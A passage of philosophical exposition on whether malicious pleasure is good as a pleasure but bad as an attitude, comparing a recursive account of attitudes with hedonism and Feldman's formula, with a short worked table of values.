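Under the starting claims, a victim's pain is evil, so a sadist's pleasure in it is evil and a bystander's distress at it is good. If a second sadist is pleased by the first one's cruelty, that pleasure is evil too, because cruelty is an evil attitude. At each step we evaluate an attitude by the value of its object, which we have already worked out, so the account is not circular. The account can also start with goods other than pleasure, such as knowledge, without changing the rule.

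The account also gives a sensible result for Smith's ball of paper. A ball landing in a bin is neither good nor evil, so neither is Smith's attitude towards it. But his pleasure is still good as a pleasure, which is all that Law's test requires.

A sadist could still choose different starting points, as a bully could replace music with bullying in the earlier recursive definition. But the starting points are stated explicitly, so we can argue about them separately from the rule.

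### A hedonist who starts from pleasure alone

A hedonist already accepts the account's two simplified starting claims. A hedonist might therefore adopt the whole account and say that malicious pleasure is good as a pleasure and bad as an attitude. On this view, there is something good in the sadist's delight, as Bentham held, but also something wrong with it, as his critics held.

Suppose the sadist gets 10 units of pleasure from the victim's pain, and each unit has *k* units of badness as an attitude. The overall value is then 10 − 10*k*.

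| *k* | Good as a pleasure | Bad as an attitude | Overall | Multiplier with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10 | −5 | +5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +10 | −20 | −10 | −1 |

For malicious pleasures, the result is the same as in Feldman's formula with a multiplier of 1 − *k*. So the hedonist can reach any verdict on the sadist that Feldman can, but on the hedonist's explanation the sadist's pleasure keeps its full value and something else counts against it.

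The account explains much less about base pleasures. Breaking crockery is neither a pleasure nor a pain, and neither is a performance of *King Lear*. If pleasure is the only basic good and pain the only basic evil, both objects are neutral, so equal amounts of pleasure in them are equally good. Porky's pleasures are also as good as the music lover's, unless he is enjoying the animals' distress. To rank pleasure in *King Lear* above pleasure in breaking crockery, the hedonist would have to count beauty or knowledge as a basic good, and would then no longer be a hedonist.

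A hedonist probably also can't say that malicious pleasure is bad as an attitude, if this means bad *for the sadist*. The sadist feels no pain, so something other than pain would be making his life worse. The hedonist could reply that the bad thing is still a pleasure, so only pleasures and pains have final value or disvalue. But a malicious wish that brings no pleasure seems to be the same sort of bad attitude. It would be arbitrary to say that the father who wants his son to die is harmed by this attitude only if he enjoys the thought. And if the wish alone makes his life go worse, hedonism is false.

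The rule also implies that the bystander's distress at the torture is a good attitude. If having this attitude makes the bystander better off in some respect, then compassion is good for people apart from any pleasure it brings, and again hedonism is false.

None of this follows if the verdicts on attitudes are about virtue and vice, the subject of Hurka's book. A hedonist about well-being can say that compassion is a virtue and malice a vice, and that neither fact by itself makes anyone's life go better or worse for them. On this view, the novelist is being spiteful but still gains 10 units from his evening with the review.
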